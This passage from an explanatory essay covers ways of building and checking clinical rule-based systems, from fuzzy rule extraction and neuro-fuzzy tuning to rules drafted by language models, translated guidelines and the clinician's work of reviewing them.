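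3. The program multiplies the degrees to get the rule's strength, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.
4. It does the same for every record. Where two rules have the same conditions and different conclusions, it keeps the stronger one. Patient B also had a high temperature (0.6) and a fast heart rate (0.7), but the stay was short (0.9). That rule has a strength of 0.378, so the program discards it.
5. The inference engine applies the remaining rules to new patients and reduces the result to one figure.

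There can never be more rules than records, so the rules do not multiply with each added variable as the lines of a questionnaire do. A combination that occurs in no record gets no rule, though an expert can add one. The fourth step is crude because the program compares the strength of single rules and does not count them, so twenty patients like B would still be outweighed by one patient like A. Wang and Mendel let an expert mark each record with a degree of trust, which lowers the strength of rules from doubtful records, but somebody then has to judge the records.

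Rules can also be extracted from a neural network, a program that learns from cases by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Hayashi's *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules* describes a network built with data on 536 Japanese hospital patients, each with one of four liver or bile-duct disorders. Of the 163 patients reserved for testing, the network diagnosed 75.5% correctly, compared with 65.0% for a standard statistical method. Another program then searched for combinations of findings that settled a diagnosis regardless of any missing findings, and wrote them as 48 fuzzy rules. Of these, 36 ruled out a disease and 12 confirmed one.

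The program used the network's connections to calculate a label for each condition, such as "very important". Hayashi reported 87.7% accuracy for twelve of the rules but did not say which patients this figure covered. The network was right about every patient it had learned from, so if the figure includes those patients, it is little evidence of the rules' accuracy on new ones.

### What "low" means after tuning

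Tuning starts from existing curves. A neuro-fuzzy system treats the limits of each curve as adjustable numbers, like the weights in a neural network, and shifts them slightly after each case to reduce the error.

An invented example is the rule IF potassium is low, THEN expect a heart-rhythm disorder. The physicians have said that "low" applies fully below 3.0 mmol/l and not at all above 3.5. A patient with a level of 3.4 has low potassium to degree 0.2, but the record shows that this patient developed a rhythm disorder, so the error is 0.8. The program raises the upper limit by a tenth of the error, to 3.58, and the patient's potassium now counts as low to degree 0.31.

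Training on several thousand records might move the upper limit for low potassium to 4.2. A level of 3.6, which most laboratories report as normal, would then be low to degree 0.5. The predictions may well have improved, possibly because the risk begins at levels that doctors consider harmless, or because many of the patients took an unrecorded drug that affects both potassium and heart rhythm. The rule's wording is unchanged in either case, so a physician who approved it would have in mind a different group of patients from the one it applies to.

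What clinicians mean by such words also varies. Kuncheva and Steimann note that "high" blood pressure depends on the patient's usual pressure, the expert asked and the situation, so a pressure considered high during an anaesthetic may be normal at other times. But when clinicians supply the curve, somebody can at least say what the word was meant to cover.

Kuncheva and Steimann thought that transparency and accuracy conflict more as a system grows, until one can hardly have both. They cited NEFCLASS, a neuro-fuzzy program by Detlef Nauck and Rudolf Kruse, as an attempt to balance the two. It prunes the rules and limits how the curves that define words such as "low" and "normal" may move, so that, for example, "low" cannot end up above "normal". Both could still drift upwards together, away from their clinical meaning. A simple precaution would be to print the tuned limits beside each word,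 so that the physician reads "potassium low (below 4.2)" and can object.

### Extracting an expert system from a language model

A person can question a language model much as a knowledge engineer questions a specialist. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) describe a program that automates this. It prompts the model for concepts related to a topic and the relations between them, then repeats this for each new concept, down to a chosen depth. It writes the answers as statements in Prolog, a programming language in which an inference engine can combine facts and rules.

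The topics came from history, literature and philosophy, not medicine. The researchers checked ten random lines from each of 25 knowledge bases per model against encyclopaedias and academic sources. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got two of its 250 lines wrong (99.2% correct) and GPT-4.1 got one of its 250 wrong (99.6% correct). Newer models have since replaced both.

These scores are high, but the sample consists largely of facts that one can look up, such as who wrote a book. No encyclopaedia lists how strongly a raised uric acid level suggests gout. The check could count wrong lines but not missing ones. An automatic comparison with Wikidata, a public database, confirmed only 36 of 76 facts at first. Of the 26 apparent contradictions, 24 were mix-ups over names, as when a search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film.

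The method yields about 25,000 facts in an hour for roughly $10.50, with 30 related concepts per question and two further rounds of questions.

### Rules proposed by a model and selected on patient data

Testing each rule on patient data avoids relying on the language model alone. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) did this with GPT-5 in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*. Their system, AgentScore, produces short checklists in which every rule that applies adds one point.

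1. GPT-5 receives a description of the data and summary statistics, but no individual records. It proposes rules of permitted kinds, such as a threshold, a ratio or a change over time.
2. An ordinary program tests each rule on patient data. It drops rules that predict poorly and rules that pick out much the same patients as one it has already kept.
3. A second language-model step rejects rules that make no medical sense.
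4. A third step assembles a checklist from the remaining rules, and the program measures how well it predicts and sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

One checklist estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Two points mean high risk. A patient gets one point for each of these:

* lung function (the volume of air breathed out in one second, as a share of the predicted value) at least 15% below the best of the past five years
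* lung function of 50% or less
* lung function of 30% or less
* at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 days at home

A patient with lung function of 28% meets both the second and third conditions, and so counts as high risk whatever the other answers are. To that extent, the checklist reproduces a 30% cut-off that doctors already use widely.

The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a patient who had the outcome scores higher than one who did not, so guessing would give 0.5. Over eight prediction tasks, AgentScore averaged 0.71. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 0.72 without being limited to a checklist, and FasterRisk, the best rival method for making simple point scores, reached 0.68. When a language model worked alone, without tests on patient data, its rules sounded sensible but reached 0.59, not much better than guessing.

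Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four of AgentScore's checklists with FasterRisk's. They judged AgentScore's closer to the reasoning in guidelines in 85% of comparisons and preferred to use them in 81%. The researchers had told them to assume that both predicted equally well, so the clinicians were giving opinions about form and convenience, not vouching for the individual rules.

In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the rules as a short Python program. The model starts from a statistical summary of the training data and its own medical knowledge, which supplies likely thresholds for variables such as age or blood pressure. It then makes small edits in response to the program's errors, and the system keeps every valid version so that people can trace the changes. On data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and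 from intensive-care databases, the rules predicted about as well as the leading methods. They did best when there were few patients or the outcome was rare.

When a hospital begins to record a new test or drops an old one, the system revises the existing rules instead of starting again. This is a sensible way to handle the maintenance problem that defeated GARVAN-ES1, but the thresholds a specialist would once have supplied now come partly from the model.

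### Fuzzy rules from clinical texts

Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, kept fuzzy rules and used GPT-4o to read the doctor's notes. In their worked example, a 58-year-old man has felt heaviness in his chest when climbing stairs. The model turns the note into separate facts, and a second pass removes any that the note does not support, such as nausea, which the man had denied. Chest pain gets a weight of 0.8. The rules then give stable angina 0.72, pain from outside the heart 0.18 and a heart attack 0.10.

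The cardiologist can correct this directly. If they think the pain is atypical and lower its weight, the score for angina falls to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of an immediate X-ray of the heart's arteries. They can also add an exception or a whole rule.

The program can also adjust the weights without a physician. Suppose that a patient has two symptoms, that the correct disease scores 0.9 and a wrong one 1.1, and that the system requires the correct disease to lead by 0.2. The correct disease is then 0.4 short of the required lead. The program divides this shortfall by twice the number of symptoms, which gives 0.1, then adds 0.1 to each of the correct disease's two weights and subtracts 0.1 from each of the wrong one's. The correct disease now scores 1.1 and the wrong one 0.9. Like Wang and Mendel's fourth step, this procedure lets a single misrecorded diagnosis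 alter the rules, although a cap limits the change from any one case.

The table gives the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list was correct.

| Test data | GPT-4o alone | Yes-or-no rules | Full fuzzy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated symptom descriptions | 39.0% | 37.4% | 44.8% |
| Patients' questions to an online medical service | 48.6% | 32.6% | 42.0% |
| Hospital records | 53.3% | not tested | 57.2% |

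The fuzzy weights and disease frequencies clearly improved on yes-or-no rules, but the comparison with GPT-4o alone gave mixed results. After Fan and colleagues removed some of the online questions, such as those about diseases missing from their knowledge base, GPT-4o alone still led by 49.9% to 47.0%. The system relies on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to read the notes, so a newer model would change the results for both.

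No physicians took part in these tests, so nobody has measured whether physicians' corrections help. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the system still relies on hand-curated rules and on membership functions that experts drew.

### Translating guidelines

A panel of experts has already agreed on the rules in a clinical guideline, so the model has less to do. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 translated recommendations from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, into rules in a logic language. Three clinicians then independently judged every rule alongside the original recommendation and a plain-English version of the rule. MYCIN's engineer had approved RULE200 in a similar back-translation, but these reviewers could compare each rule with a written source instead of relying on memory.

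The reviewers used five categories, including one for recommendations that had produced no rule and one for content that was not in the guideline. The category for missing rules is particularly useful because someone who reads only the finished rules cannot tell what is missing. The reviewers judged how faithfully the rules translated the guideline, not whether the guideline was sound.

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs from decision trees and from American and Chinese cancer guidelines. The researchers checked the code against the guidelines themselves and state that this was not independent clinical validation. The programs apply the conditions, but a language model still decides whether a patient meets each one, so it now has to interpret words like MYCIN's "adequate" when a guideline depends on them.

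### Training a model on experts' rules

Developers can also use experts' rules to train a language model. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that judges whether another system's medical answer is safe. In one of the report's test cases, an answer recommends a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol level of 195 and cites an American guideline. The guideline excludes patients above 190, so the cited rule does not apply, although the drug may well be right for the patient.

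The team trained versions of the open model Qwen3.5 in three stages on a hierarchy of safety rules written by medical experts. The first stage used clinical guidelines and protocols, and the second used answers already labelled safe or unsafe. In the third, the team rewarded the model for picking the rule that an unsafe answer had broken and for judging cases against a given rule. The team reworded the rules in several ways so that the model could not simply memorise them.

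This last stage made a clear difference. Giving the untrained middle-sized model the relevant rule slightly lowered its average score, from 79.4 to 78.1 out of 100. After all three stages, giving it the rule raised the score from 86.6 to 90.2. A model trained on the rules of two areas, such as ethics and compliance, also did better than the untrained one on a third area whose rules it had not been trained on. The gain was 5 to 9 points for the smallest model and 1 to 6 for the largest.

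The final model combined this training with five other skills, including arithmetic and reading laboratory reports. Its largest version averaged 87.4 on the team's 11 tests, against 84.8 for Claude Fable 5. Licensed physicians reviewed 500 test labels in each of three areas and found 96.0% to 99.2% of them correct, so the labels are fairly reliable. Both models did much worse on drug interactions, where the largest version scored 59.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 57.2.

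In the team's training examples, a drug with any recorded interaction, even a minor one, counted as unsafe. A program can easily apply that rule, but many doctors would accept a minor interaction if the drug's benefits justified it. Training on rules also loses one advantage of a rule base, because once a model has learned a rule, a physician can no longer correct it in one place.

### The clinician as checker

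Checking a rule is quicker than stating one, but a language model can produce far more rules than a specialist ever did. At ten seconds a line, reading 25,000 lines takes 69 hours. If 0.8% of the lines are wrong, as in the sample from Claude Sonnet 3.7, there are about 200 errors, and a sample gives only their rough number, not their locations. Using three independent reviewers would triple the hours. Testing the rules on patient data first, as AgentScore does, leaves much less to read. With the earlier method of ripple-down rules, experts avoided this reading because they were asked for a correction only when the system got a real case wrong.

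Clinicians also still disagree with one another, and having them check drafted rules may hide this. A clinician who reads a fluent, sensible rule may accept it without first considering what they would have written, much as the Plymouth experts deferred to their program. One remedy is to ask for the clinician's own version first, as the MYCIN group did in its third study.

Missing context is harder to restore. Shi and Bucher (2025), in *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System*, used two small open models to help build rules that find surgical infections in doctors' notes. The models picked out 98% and 99% of the passages that human annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 8% to 10% of the passages the models picked. Larger models might do better, but much of the disagreement arose because the models saw one passage at a time, while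 the annotators saw the whole note. For example, "Right groin incision healing well" helps to rule out an infection after a groin operation but is irrelevant after chest surgery.

Like those models, clinicians who approve rules one by one can miss contradictions between rules, such as those in CADIAG-2. They still need programs that search for such contradictions.

Plausible but wrong rules are the most awkward problem, because a language model's mistakes tend to read well, as did the rule bases that people with no expertise wrote at Nottingham. Testing against patient data will expose a rule that predicts nothing, but it helps less with a rule that predicts for a reason that may not last. In the cystic fibrosis checklist, long courses of intravenous antibiotics probably indicate danger because doctors give them to patients who are doing badly. If a clinic began to treat patients earlier,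 healthier patients would also get the point for antibiotics. The rule makes medical sense, so it would pass a plausibility check, and a busy specialist might accept it too unless somebody asked how the clinic decides whom to treat.
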